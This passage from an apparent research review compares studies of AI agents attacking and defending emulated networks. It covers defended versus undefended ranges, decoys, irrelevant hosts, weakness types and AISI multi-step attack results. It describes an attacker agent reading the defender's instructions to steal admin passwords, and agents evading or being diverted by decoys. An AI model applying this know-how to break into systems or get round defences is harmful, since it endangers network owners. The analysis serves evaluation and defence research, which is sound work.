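| EnterpriseA, no defender | 20 of 30 | 22 | – | 20 of 30 | 22 | – |
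| One web server | 18 | 34 | $2.10 | 18 | 47 | $11 |
| Management database | 20 | 26 | $2.30 | 20 | 51 | $15 |
| One staff machine | 21 | 23 | $1.85 | 20 | 32 | $2.65 |
| Every host | 0 | – | $63 | 0 | – | $2.15 |
| Central manager | 0 | – | $1.31 | 0 | – | $2.05 |

The undefended results appear under both models because there was only one baseline per network.

Defending one machine made little difference on EnterpriseA, because at least nine of the identical web servers stayed open. The attacker lost two flags when the defender was on a web server, but this was partly due to a mistake by the defender. It set the firewall to refuse all traffic before adding any exceptions, which locked out everyone, including itself. The attacker could then no longer reach that web server or the one staff machine it led to.

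On EquifaxSmall, the attacker got in through the other web server and took four flags, all from the databases. One of the two missing flags was therefore on a machine that the attacker had entered and nobody was defending. The attacker took its first flag late in both sessions, at 38 and 53 minutes, so it may have run out of time.

The attacker captured no flags when there were defenders on every host or a central manager. The defenders restricted remote logins, closed off network connections and removed programs that ran with unnecessary privileges. Defenders running Alias2-mini finished in 3 to 5 minutes, and those running Opus in 4 to 15. Without defenders, the attacker had needed at least 22 minutes to capture its first flag, so the defenders had usually finished before it would have captured one.

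These sessions are therefore evidence about hardening, the removal of weaknesses, more than about responding to an intruder. A script that applied the same settings at the start and then stopped might have done just as well. The researchers didn't test one, so we can't conclude from this result that the defender's continued presence added anything.

The central manager was the cheapest way to protect the whole network, at $1.31 to $6.41 per session. The other costs for alias2-mini are hard to believe, because six copies cost $51 on the small network while thirty copies cost $2.15 on the large one.

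### How the percentages overstate the effect

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* reports a defence success of 40% for the session in which Opus defended one EnterpriseA web server, because the attacker missed 12 of 30 flags. But the attacker missed 10 flags even without a defender, so it captured only 2 fewer with one, a drop from 20 flags (66.7%) to 18 (60%).

The same formula gives the defender on the management database a score of 33%, although the attacker took as many flags as it did without a defender. It gives the Opus defender on a staff machine 30%, although the attacker took one more flag than it did unopposed. The formula doesn't cause this problem on EquifaxSmall, because the baseline there was 6 of 6.

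The paper's main claim is that defenders reduced attacker success to 0–55%, but the attacker took 60–70% of the flags in every session with one defended host. The 55% figure seems to come from one of the professional ranges, where the attacker took 6 hosts instead of 11. When alias2-mini defended the same range, the attacker took 11 again.

Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes the agent software and alias2-mini, or for CYBER RANGES, which sells the professional ranges. Both companies would benefit from a finding that ordinary ranges have become too easy and that AI defenders can make them hard again. The paper declares no competing interests. However, its tables, unlike those in many vendors' studies, are detailed enough for a reader to correct the headline claim.

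### How much could be chance?

The paper doesn't state how many sessions each MHBench result is based on, so it is safest to assume one. Thirty flags in one session are not thirty independent observations, because an attacker that can't get into the network misses all of them.

Single sessions are weak evidence of small differences. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) repeated the same attack 100 times with each of four models, keeping the target and instructions fixed, and found that results varied widely for all four. GPT-4o-mini, for example, reused credentials from one service on another at a rate of 49%. On a network where that step opens the way to the databases, a single session with such a model would have a roughly even chance of reaching them.

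The EnterpriseA results give a rough measure of this variation. In two sessions, the defender was on the management database, which the attacker never reached, so it should have had no effect. The first flag came at 26 minutes in one session and 51 in the other, compared with 22 in the baseline. A delay of 29 minutes can therefore occur when the defender does nothing relevant. No delay in the sessions with a single defended host was longer than that, so these delays can't be attributed to the defence.

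In the baseline, the attacker had already taken every machine outside the database network. If the count is right, the extra flag in the staff-machine session, its 21st, means that the attacker also got into at least one database machine.

The defenders clearly stopped the attack when they had whole-network placements. The attacker captured no flags in any of the eight combinations of network, model and whole-network placement. These zeros are much harder to attribute to luck, because even if an undefended session had a 50% chance of ending with no flags, eight such sessions in a row would happen only 0.4% of the time.

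### Did the servers still work?

A defender can stop any network attack by disconnecting everything. The researchers instructed their MHBench defenders to keep services running, but on EnterpriseA the whole-network defenders made every server unreachable. The paper does not report checking whether legitimate users could still connect. If they couldn't, the defenders caused an outage to prevent a break-in that might not have happened.

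Some of the same researchers had already measured how much this matters. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran 23 matches of 15 minutes each between two teams of agents. Each team defended one machine and attacked the other team's identical copy. Claude Sonnet 4 powered both the attacking and defending agents, and a monitoring system checked whether each team's services stayed up.

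| What counted as a successful defence | Share of 46 team results |
|---|---|
| The defender fixed at least one weakness | 54.3% |
| It also kept all services available | 23.9% |
| In addition, the opponent never got in | 15.2% |

More than half of the defenders' apparent successes no longer counted once the services had to stay up. Attackers gained access in 28.3% of cases, so whether defence or attack looks stronger depends on which defence figure is compared with it. These matches had no undefended setting, so they can't show how much the defenders reduced attackers' success. They do show that counting prevented attacks without checking availability can greatly overstate an AI defender's performance.

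Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026), in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, penalised defenders for lost service as well as for intrusions. The defenders could switch a machine off or disconnect it from the other sub-networks. The range had 37 virtual machines, with simulated staff doing office work. The attacker, an automated tool without a language model, ran for two hours, about as long as it needed to reach its goals with no defence.

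A simple rule-based defender that acted on every alert stopped the attack effectively, but it also greatly reduced availability because some alerts came from ordinary activity. Defenders trained by reinforcement learning did better overall, and five people experienced in reading security logs did best. The humans' main advantage was in handling false alarms. A range with no legitimate users can't test that skill, because a defender there loses nothing by treating every alert as an attack.

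*COHORT* (Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of defended and undefended networks that includes a service check. A team of language-model agents proposed a defence and applied it to an emulated company network. The researchers ran the same scripted attack with and without the defence and compared how far it got. They also checked that machines could still reach one another and the internet.

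Across three network sizes and four kinds of attack, 46.7% of the defences both slowed the attack and passed the connection checks, compared with 10.7% when a single agent did all the work. When approved defences were added one after another, the first four cut the number of successful attack steps by 52%, and adding more brought no further improvement.

That falls far short of the total denial on MHBench. The two studies differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to the connection checks, but the comparison suggests that the MHBench zeros may not be typical for a defender who has to keep a company running. Even the 52% may overstate how well the defence works. Frydman and colleagues used a scripted attacker so that any change in the result would come from the defence, but a script can't look for another way in, as the agent on EquifaxSmall did when it found one web server protected. The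 connection checks were also basic enough that a network could pass them while its payroll system was down.

### Defenders on the professional ranges

The two professional ranges in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* are a better test of whether a defender can respond. The defenders had 30 minutes to prepare, full documentation of the network, administrator passwords and access to the monitoring systems. The attacker started outside the network and had to discover what was in it. The researchers ran one session per range with each defender model.

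| Range and defender | Length of session | Hosts taken |
|---|---|---|
| Company range, none | 5 h 04 min | 6 of 13 |
| Company range, none | 4 h 11 min | 11 of 13 |
| Company range, Opus 4.6 | 12 h 09 min | 6 of 13 |
| Company range, alias2-mini | 4 h 45 min | 11 of 13 |
| Two-organisation range, none | 4 h 10 min | 3 of 15 |
| Two-organisation range, none | 10 h 05 min | 3 of 15 |
| Two-organisation range, none | 11 h 24 min | 8 of 15 |
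| Two-organisation range, none | 22 h 18 min | All (16, including one not in the original 15) |
| Two-organisation range, Opus 4.6 | 6 h 53 min | 0 of 15 |
| Two-organisation range, alias2-mini | 4 h 39 min | 0 of 15 |

On the company range, the Opus defender reset passwords across the whole network and blocked thousands of login attempts, but it left the default passwords on the monitoring systems. The attacker logged in to those systems and found a record of the defender's commands, which included a new administrator password. The attacker then took control of the company's central account system.

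The paper reports that this defender tripled the time to compromise and cut the number of hosts taken from 11 to 6. Both comparisons use the better of the two undefended sessions. The other undefended session also ended with 6 hosts taken, although crashes on the staff machines had held the attacker back. The tripling is doubtful too, because it compares the lengths of whole sessions. In the defended session, the attacker copied the password data for the entire network after about four and a half hours, more than seven hours before the session ended. An undefended attacker finished in a little over four hours, so the defender may have delayed the decisive step only slightly.

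Alias2-mini noticed the attacker on the company range after about 20 minutes, while Opus took about two hours. The paper calls this ten times faster, but the times it reports differ by a factor of about six. Detecting the attacker early didn't help, because alias2-mini never changed the passwords that the attacker was using. After four hours it locked itself out of its own machine. The attacker took 11 hosts, as many as in the better undefended session, and needed only about half an hour longer.

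The study's clearest example of a defender detecting an attacker and shutting it out was the Opus defender on the two-organisation range. It tightened the outer firewalls before the attack began, detected the attacker 32 minutes after its first scan and blocked its address within another 16 minutes. The attacker spent the next six hours trying to get back in and took no hosts.

Yet the attacker also took nothing when alias2-mini defended that range, even though alias2-mini did almost nothing useful. It put firewall rules on its own machine instead of the network's firewalls, watched the wrong part of the network and never detected the attack. The researchers credit the result to the range's built-in strong passwords and automatic limits on login attempts, but the attacker got past the same protections in every undefended session. So either alias2-mini helped in some way that isn't recorded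 in the logs, or the attacker had an unlucky session. If bad luck can leave the attacker with nothing, it could also explain the result against Opus.

Comparing 16 hosts without defenders to none with them also leaves out time. The attacker took the 16 hosts over about 48 hours of undefended sessions, while the researchers stopped the defended sessions after 4 h 39 min and 6 h 53 min because the attacker was no longer making progress. A fairer baseline is the undefended session of 4 h 10 min, in which the attacker took three hosts, all firewalls. Compared with that session, the defenders' effect was about three hosts. This baseline is also uncertain, because the undefended sessions probably weren't fresh starts. The paper describes the ten-hour one as re-confirming access the attacker already had.

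The conditions favoured the defenders in several ways. They knew that an attack was about to start, and nobody had to approve their changes, though few companies would let one operator reset every password in half an hour. They also knew more about the network than the attacker did. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* defends this as realistic because companies know their own networks better than intruders. That is partly fair, but many companies lack a complete and current map. The attacker also worked from a single machine, so the defenders could shut it out by blocking one address.

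The attacker had its own unrealistic advantage in an early session, when both agents shared a computer. It read the defender's instructions, which contained the administrator passwords, and used those passwords to get around the defences. The researchers then moved the agents to separate machines and put the defender's machine off limits. Both changes were necessary for a fair test, although a real intruder could attack the defender's computer.

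### Stronger and weaker defenders

Other recent studies compare defenders with one another but don't test an undefended network. Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *ZERO-APT*, found that attackers succeeded less often as an AI defender grew stronger, but their weakest setting already included a defender. Du (2026) reports that a defender that learned between rounds cut an attacker's success rate from 72% to 5% over six rounds. But the tests included a network of only three hosts, and a defender that repeatedly faces the same small network may learn its particular weak points. *Establishing Systems Level Competitive Leaderboards for Network Security*, from Carnegie Mellon University, describes early results in which AI defenders can stop AI attackers, but gives no figures.

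Quieter attackers could change these results, as could stronger defenders. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* instructed its attacker to work slowly and blend in with normal traffic. The attacker still set off thousands of alerts, which the paper acknowledges probably made its defenders look better at detection than they would be against a more careful opponent. Evaluators mostly use undefended ranges, where an agent gains nothing by being careful, so its score there is weak evidence of whether it could be careful if it needed to.

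## Do decoys, irrelevant hosts and everyday activity slow agents down?

Researchers use "noise" to mean at least four things: hosts and services with no weakness that an attacker can use; the traffic, files and logins that staff create; decoys, which are fake machines, files or passwords that defenders plant to mislead intruders; and occasional failures in an agent's tools or connections.

| Kind of noise | How it can hurt the agent | How it can help the agent |
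|---|---|---|
| Hosts and services with no useful weakness | It spends steps testing them, and scan results fill its memory | Rarely, unless the builders missed a weakness |
| Everyday activity | It has to read irrelevant files, and the network changes while it works | Staff leave passwords and open sessions, and their activity hides the attack |
| Decoys | It attacks fake machines or reports fake data as the real thing | Rarely |
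| Unreliable tools or connections | It repeats steps or gives up on an attack that would have worked | Not at all |

Noise should hinder agents most while they are still looking for a weakness, because it gives them more tool output to misread. Agents are already worse at finding weaknesses than at exploiting them. *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* (2026) tested five agents on 50 web weaknesses. Given an accurate description of the weakness, the agents exploited up to 90%. On their own they found only about 50%, mainly because they misread the output of their tools.

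Noise may also slow an agent down without lowering its success rate. Suppose an agent has 40 steps and uses 8 to scan a machine and 8 to test each service, so it can test four services. If only one service is vulnerable and the agent tests them in random order, it always reaches the vulnerable one when there are three harmless services, but only half the time when there are seven. An agent that could recognise the vulnerable service from the scan would not be slowed or stopped in either case.

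### Extra services on one machine

*The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of harmless services, with 19 models and 300 servers. The researchers built ten servers for each of 30 known flaws that let an attacker run commands on a machine. In each set of ten, five servers ran one service with no known weakness beside the vulnerable one, and the other five ran three such services. The agent was given only the server's address and had about 40 steps or 40 minutes. Each model had three attempts per server and needed to succeed only once.

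The models' average success rate was 38.9% with one sound service and 36.2% with three. This is a drop of 2.7 percentage points; the 7.3% difference given in the paper is relative. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, barely changed (69.3% to 68.7%). Qwen3-32B fell the most, from 29.3% to 17.3%, but the largest of 19 differences is probably partly due to chance.

This is a proper ablation, because every flaw appears equally often in both groups. Its main limitation is that many failures had nothing to do with noise. Luo and colleagues attribute 46% of failures to inadequate tools and 42% to agents using tools badly, which leaves 12% for all other causes, including time wasted on services that have no flaw. If the toolkit has no working attack for a flaw, the agent will fail no matter how little noise there is.

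One of the tool errors involves noise. Agents often began with a quick scan that covers only part of a machine. If it found nothing, they usually ran a full scan and discovered the vulnerable service. But if it found a secure service, some agents assumed they had seen everything and attacked that service for the rest of the run. Even one secure service can therefore act as an accidental decoy. Every server in the study had at least one, so comparing servers that had one with servers that had three may miss much of this effect.

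An earlier benchmark, TermiBench, does include machines with no sound services. *Shell or Nothing* (Mai, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with the 300-server study, used it to test models on 230 single-host targets. Thirty targets had only a vulnerable service. The other 200 also had one, three, five or seven sound services, with 50 targets at each level. Each model had five attempts per target and needed to succeed only once. The table shows success rates with TermiAgent, the team's own harness.

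| Model | No sound services | One | Three | Five | Seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 30% | 42% | 42% | 34% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 57% | 62% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| Qwen3-30B | 40% | 40% | 42% | 58% | 72% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47% | 52% | 34% | 60% | 48% |

The 34% for Qwen3-8B may be a misprint. The model's five counts add up to 111 successes, but the paper gives a total of 131. If the count for three sound services were 37 instead of 17, the counts would add up to 131 and the rate would be 74%.

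Success rates don't fall steadily as services are added. DeepSeek-V3 did slightly worse on the machines with the most services than on those with the fewest, while Qwen3-30B did much better, an improvement that the extra secure services are very unlikely to explain. Mai and colleagues drew the 50 targets at each level at random, so the levels contain different mixtures of flaws. With samples this small, chance alone could also produce gaps of 10 percentage points. The results make a large drop in success unlikely, but a moderate one could easily have gone undetected.

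Extra services may hinder a weaker harness more. VulnBot, an earlier system run with the same four models on the same benchmark, succeeded in 21 of 520 cases (4.0%) on machines with up to three non-vulnerable services and in 6 of 400 (1.5%) on machines with five or seven. The success rate fell by more than half, but both rates are close to zero.

Noise can also fill the agent's memory. TermiAgent normally gives the model only the parts of its record relevant to the next step. When Mai and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B the whole record instead, the agent lost 79 of its 118 successes. They argue that selective memory is critical on crowded machines, because the largest group of losses, nearly 20, came from machines with seven secure services. But the agent had also succeeded most often on those machines. It lost just over half of its 36 successes there and more than 70% of its 82 successes elsewhere.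 A long record hurts this agent, but secure services may not be what makes the record too long.

Both studies count a target as solved if any attempt succeeds, which can hide the effect of noise. Suppose noise cuts an agent's chance of success from 70% to 50% per attempt. Its chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts falls only from 99.8% to 96.9%.

### Mixed targets in PACEbench

*PACEbench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) seems to show a much larger effect. It tested seven models on 17 flaws one at a time, then on seven tasks with several targets side by side. The agent could reach every target from the start and had five attempts at each task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model, exploited 7 of the 17 single targets (41%) but 5 of the 19 vulnerable targets in the multi-target tasks (26%). GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 35% to 26%.

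The paper concludes that harmless hosts severely weaken agents' ability to choose targets. However, only two of the seven mixed tasks contain harmless hosts, and those two have 4 of the 19 vulnerable targets. The paper's example is a flaw that several models exploited when it was presented alone but none exploited in a mixed task, and that task has three vulnerable targets and no harmless hosts.

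The step limits could explain much of the drop. Agents had 80 steps for a lone target and 150 for a mixed task, which leaves 50 steps per target when a mixed task has three vulnerable targets. Memory limits probably mattered too. DeepSeek-V3, which can hold 64,000 tokens at once, exploited one lone target, and Qwen3-32B, which can hold 32,000, exploited two. Neither exploited any targets in the mixed tasks. *PACEbench* reports that such models often exceeded their token limits and stopped.

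The benchmark contains two comparisons that could isolate the effect of harmless targets. In one, the same flaw appears alone and alongside two secure applications. In the other, a set of three vulnerable targets appears with and without those two applications. The overall scores combine these tasks with the others, so they can't show the difference.

None of these three benchmarks tests irrelevant hosts in a network that an agent has to move through. The nearest controlled test is Rigaki and colleagues' NetSecGame simulation, where extra staff machines measurably lowered GPT-4's score only when a defender was active. There appears to be no controlled test of irrelevant hosts on a network of real or virtual machines. The 113 distractor hosts in the Fudan ranges would suit such a test, because a builder could switch them off without changing the attack route. Extra copies of vulnerable machines,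 as in EnterpriseA, would not work, because they add flags as well as distractions.

### Do decoys work on language models?

A small controlled test with an old model has measured the effect of decoys on networks with many hosts. *Perry* (Singer, Saquib and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Carnegie Mellon for testing deception on emulated networks of 20 to 50 hosts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made ten attempts in each setting. It stole data in two of the ten runs without decoys and in none of the 20 runs with passive decoys. If decoys had no effect, both successes would still fall in the decoy-free runs about one time in ten. The model also failed in all ten runs with a defence that monitored decoys for contact.

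The decoys clearly diverted this agent, which directed about 90% of its commands at them. If it had been choosing hosts at random, decoys would have had to outnumber real hosts nine to one to produce that share. The agent's behaviour is better evidence than its success rate, because ten runs per setting are too few to measure how much the decoys lowered that rate.

*Perry* also tested scripted attackers, and their results depended heavily on what information the attacker had. On the Equifax network, decoys with fake data and passwords delayed one attacker by 49%, but delayed another, which already had the network layout, by only 2.5%. In a separate test, the researchers placed ten decoy hosts and 50 fake passwords in each of five networks and ran two scripted attackers against them, three times each. Decoys alone lowered the share of goals reached by 14 percentage points or less in nine of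 the ten combinations of network and attacker, and from 100% to zero in the tenth. Decoys were much more effective when detailed monitoring of the hosts revealed who had touched them.

Newer models have faced decoys only on single web applications. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentSnare* that fixed decoys, such as misleading files, influenced on average fewer than a fifth of the first 20 steps taken by six models. They then used a language model to invent new fake files and records as the agent explored. Across 15 applications and four attacking models, agents spent 49.9% of their tool calls on these expanding decoys. No agent broke into the real application in three attempts, and 89.5% of the agents' claims of success rested on fake evidence. Scoring a range by agents' own reports would therefore badly overstate their success.

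*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent large reduction in break-ins from decoys. Claude Opus 4.8 broke into 26 of 40 web applications without decoys and 5 of 40 with them, with one run per application in each setting. On a fresh set of 20 applications, ARTEX, an attack framework that criminals and spies have used in real intrusions, broke into 15 without decoys and none with them. In all runs, with or without decoys, the attackers' instructions warned them to be suspicious of convenient shortcuts.

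But this defence also redirected attackers. Once an agent touched a decoy, the system sent all its later traffic to an isolated copy of the application. In about half of ARTEX's runs with decoys, its attack worked on the copy. The decoys mainly identified the attacker, and the redirection protected the real application. Roh and colleagues also cite AgentTrap, a system that leaves the real weakness within the attacker's reach. Decoys lowered attack success there from 95.8% to 79.2%. That drop is probably a better guide to the effect of decoys alone.

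Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, tried to separate the effects of deception from those of ordinary hardening on a single web service. A small model with 4 billion parameters stole the records in all 20 runs when the service leaked a real key. It failed in all 20 runs after Ghifiardi closed the leak, and in all 20 when a fake key replaced the real one. In 19 of the runs with the fake key, the system used it to identify the attacker and then cut off the attacker's access. Ghifiardi concludes that hardening prevented the thefts. That is right for this service, but because hardening alone had already reduced the model's success to zero, the experiment could not show whether the fake key would prevent any further thefts.

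| Experiment | Setting | Attacker | Success without decoys | Success with decoys | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Perry* | Many hosts | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2 of 10 | 0 of 20 | Nothing |
| Roh and colleagues | One application at a time | Claude Opus 4.8 | 26 of 40 | 5 of 40 | The system moved attackers to a copy |
| Roh and colleagues | One application at a time | ARTEX | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 | The system moved attackers to a copy |
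| Ghifiardi | One hardened service | Small Qwen model | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | The system blocked attackers |

A decoy's position also matters. In an exploratory test with a slightly larger model, Ghifiardi placed decoys beside a real leaked key. In both sessions with decoys, the agent ignored them and stole the records in six calls. In the one session without decoys, it found the key but ran out of time trying the wrong addresses. An agent with a working route probably has no reason to explore, so a decoy off that route doesn't slow it down. This explanation is more sensible than concluding from these three sessions that decoys help attackers.

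### Everyday activity

Everyday activity is the kind of noise most likely to help an attacker. Staff save passwords in documents and leave sessions open on machines that other people can reach. A range without staff may be harder in this respect than a real company. Builders can compensate by planting the passwords needed for the attack route. But if those are the only passwords on the network, the agent never has to work out which ones matter. In a real company it might find a hundred, most of them expired, and trying them all could lock accounts and set off alerts.

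Few ranges simulate everyday activity. AISI's Zero Energy range, for example, has no users. *PHASE* (2025), a paper on judging the realism of simulated users, cites a survey in which realistic traffic was a priority for only about 8% of cyber ranges.

Nyberg and colleagues ran their range 134 times, some with simulated staff and some without, to see how ordinary activity affects defenders. The automated defender with the best average score chose to wait 94% of the time and sometimes let the attacker into the staff network. Everyday activity may therefore help an intruder, because false alarms make a sensible defender more patient. However, the attacker did not use a language model, so the experiment can't show whether an AI agent would find staff files useful or distracting.

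Some ordinary users on a network may now be AI agents, and they can trigger false alarms too. In one of Ghifiardi's trials, a legitimate agent already had the correct key but used the fake one it found, and the system cut it off.

No published experiment appears to add or remove everyday activity while a language-model agent attacks a network of several hosts. Such activity might slow the agent down or help it. Background traffic alone probably matters little to an agent that doesn't monitor it, unless a defender has to pick out the attack from that traffic. Files, passwords and open sessions left by that activity could matter much more, because they can give the agent a new route.

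### Unreliable tools and connections

Most of the known tool failures come from the harness, so we can learn little about the network from them. Mai and colleagues found that PentestGPT, an older system, issued scan commands without a target address in more than half of its attempts. One of Ghifiardi's agents lost 19 of its 40 calls to a safety check in its own harness. In PACEbench, DeepSeek-R1 responded extremely slowly and scored zero on everything. The researchers suspected either an unstable connection to the model or its safety training, and treated the result as an outlier.

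Connections on real networks also drop, and services may crash when attacked. An agent whose attack fails because of such a fault may wrongly conclude that the service is not vulnerable. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, unplanned crashes held back one attacker that faced no defender, and nobody repeated that session without them. There appears to be no controlled experiment, on one host or many, that introduces faults at a known rate and measures how much an agent's success changes.

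## Does the kind of weakness in the network matter?

Two networks with the same hosts and layout can be open to attack for different reasons. A server on one may run old software with a published flaw, while an administrator on the other may have kept the factory password. An agent needs different skills to exploit each, so a test network with only one kind of weakness may cover only some of the skills a real intrusion requires.

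| Kind of weakness | What is wrong | What it mainly demands of an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Known software flaw | A public catalogue lists the flaw, but the owner hasn't installed the fix | Recall: recognising the software and remembering how its flaw works |
| Unknown software flaw | The software has a flaw that its makers don't know about | Experiment: trying unusual inputs and working out what the results mean |
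| Misconfiguration | The software works as designed, but someone set it up carelessly | Search and reasoning about how several settings combine |
| Reused or default credentials | One password opens several machines, or nobody changed the original one | Search and patience: reading many files and trying what they contain elsewhere |
| Weakness in industrial equipment | A device that controls pumps or power lines obeys any machine that can reach it | Knowledge of unusual devices, and patience with slow physical processes |

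Real intrusions often combine several kinds of weakness. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025), the later version of the MHBench paper, describes the 2017 attack on the credit agency Equifax. The attackers got in through a flaw that had been public for two months, then found database passwords in plain text.

### What each kind demands

Agents can remember a known flaw and still fail to exploit it. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026) examines how automated systems handled a web server with a known flaw. In some runs, the system identified the server's version but didn't connect it to the flaw. In others, it identified the flaw but couldn't construct a working attack. One system succeeded consistently because its builders had stored a working attack in its knowledge base. A test network with many well-known flaws may therefore measure the contents of the harness as much as the model's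 ability.

Yu, Li and Mei (2026), in *From Assistant to Agent*, checked by hand 360 runs in which three agent systems, each with two different models, attempted 20 tasks with known flaws. The agents had trouble constructing attacks, choosing which path to pursue, understanding the target's set-up and checking whether an attack had worked. Chance also affects the outcome. Liu and colleagues describe two attempts by GPT-5.5 on the same vulnerable service. It failed when it used a standard attack toolkit, but took over the host when it wrote its own attack.

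Weaknesses outside the public catalogue are harder to look up. *PentestEval* (2025) found that models easily collect information on catalogued weaknesses because the entries follow a fixed format. Information about other weaknesses is scattered across blog posts and forums, and models often gathered far more candidates than real weaknesses. Most of the candidates were wrong.

Agents can find such weaknesses by experiment, though. GPT-5.5 discovered a previously unknown flaw in ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images, while Liu and colleagues were testing the model on something else. The five-step route that a model found through AISI's own research platform depended on a misconfiguration nobody had noticed. AISI's engineers could follow the route but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. When AISI had models read the platform's source code instead, they produced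 more reports of serious problems, but many of these were minor or impossible to exploit. Experimenting on the live system seems to have been the better way to find out which settings mattered.

Agents need less ingenuity to exploit reused passwords. The company range in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* relied heavily on default passwords and passwords that worked in several places, and the agent took over most of the hosts it found there.

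*From Capabilities to Performance* (2025) gives success rates by kind of task for six systems. Four did better at attacks on credentials than at exploiting known flaws, and two did worse. PentestGPT scored 71% on credentials and 45% on known flaws, while PenHeal scored 60% and 80%. The two groups contained different tasks that weren't matched for difficulty, so these figures can't show which kind is easier. But the order differed between systems, which suggests that any ranking would depend on the harness.

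### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's two older ranges each combine several skills in one long attack. In The Last Ones, the agent must copy sensitive data from a protected database inside a simulated company network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. The attack involves exploiting software, stealing credentials, moving between hosts and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). Cooling Tower is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

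AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and a newer version of it later. The table combines these results with two reports on GPT-5.5.

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with 10 million tokens | 1.7 steps on average | – |
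| Claude Opus 4.6, with 10 million tokens | 9.8 steps on average | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with up to 100 million tokens | 16 steps on average | – |
| Most recent models in the seven-model comparison | Best single run: 22 steps | 1.2–1.4 steps on average, at most 3 |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 22 steps on average, 3 of 10 runs complete | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5, first report | 2 of 10 runs complete | Not completed |
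| GPT-5.5, later report | 3 of 10 runs complete | – |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 runs complete | 3 of 10 runs complete |

The April results come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, and the first GPT-5.5 results come from Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI published the last two rows together and did not explain why the GPT-5.5 figure changed from two to three.

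Averages hide where individual runs stopped. In April, three of Mythos Preview's ten runs completed all 32 steps. The average across all ten was 22, so the seven failed runs must have averaged about 18 steps ((220 − 96) / 7), slightly more than half.

The later steps may well be harder, at least for people. AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 14 hours for the whole attack, and about 6 hours for the 22 steps in the best early run. The remaining ten steps would take 8 hours, or 48 minutes each, compared with 16 minutes each for the other 22. AISI later raised its estimate for the whole range to 20 hours. Human time is only a rough guide to how hard a step is for a model, because AISI notes that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, and have little trouble with others that people find hard.

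### Why a stopping point is weak evidence of difficulty

In Cooling Tower, only runs that complete the earlier steps attempt the later ones, so the early results don't establish that agents are bad at attacking industrial equipment.

If an agent has a 57% chance of getting through each of the seven steps, the average run completes 1.3 steps, which matches the 1.2 to 1.4 that AISI measured. Only 3.4% of runs (0.57⁶) would attempt the last step, and a set of ten runs would have less than a one-in-three chance of including such an attempt. The early results are therefore consistent both with seven equally hard steps and with an easy first step followed by a very hard second one, and they provide almost no evidence about how hard step seven is.

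Mythos Preview's failure in April is a real example. The model got stuck in the ordinary office technology sections of Cooling Tower before it reached the industrial equipment, so AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily show it was bad at industrial attacks. AISI did not identify the weakness or the missing skill that stopped the model.

This problem will affect most realistic industrial ranges, because companies deliberately put industrial equipment behind other networks. *BlueSTAR* (2026), which tests AI defenders, uses one range that controls power distribution and another that controls a water tank. In both, an attacker can reach the industrial equipment only through the company's main network. The general attack scenario in *Enabling End-to-End APT Emulation in Industrial Environments* (2026) also begins with a deceptive email, crosses the office network with stolen credentials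 and reaches the industrial equipment last.

The newer version of Mythos Preview completed all seven steps in three of ten runs, so it was capable of getting through the industrial part. AISI did not report where the other seven runs stopped. The same model completed The Last Ones in six of ten runs, but with so few runs, a gap of 30 percentage points could easily be chance. Even if the gap were real, it would be weak evidence about industrial weaknesses, because the two ranges have different layouts and steps. AISI has since moved to a harder range, Zero Energy.

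Unknown flaws can also go untested because they come late in an attack chain. In the range where agents took over a company wiki but failed to search it properly, the wiki held the credentials for a source code repository. The agent was supposed to read that code and discover a new flaw in another application. None of the agents got that far, so the range did not test whether they could find it.

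*RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran enough tests to examine each step separately. Its benchmark, RangeBench, contains 1,148 ranges, each with three vulnerable machines in a row. The agent has to take over one machine before it can reach the next. Kimi-K3, the best of four models, took over the first machine in 73.8% of runs, the first two in 64.2% and all three in 55.7%.

Kimi-K3 took the first machine in 74% of its runs. It took the second and third machines 87% of the time each, counting only runs that got to them, so there is no sign that the later weaknesses were harder. The agents also had less of their one-hour limit left for the later machines. Jiang and colleagues conclude that agents have trouble sustaining an attack, because about a quarter of the Kimi-K3 runs that took the first machine failed to finish. But those runs had two more machines to take, and overall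 success drops because a run has to succeed three times.

Even these rates are an imperfect measure of difficulty, because the rates for later stages exclude ranges where the agent fails at the first machine, and those may be the ranges with unusual software throughout. Jiang and colleagues point out that a proper test would start every run from the same foothold beyond the first machine.

### Giving or withholding a description of the flaw

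Researchers can make a known flaw resemble an unknown one by not telling the agent about it. This is close to an ablation because the network stays the same, but it changes what the agent knows rather than the flaw itself.

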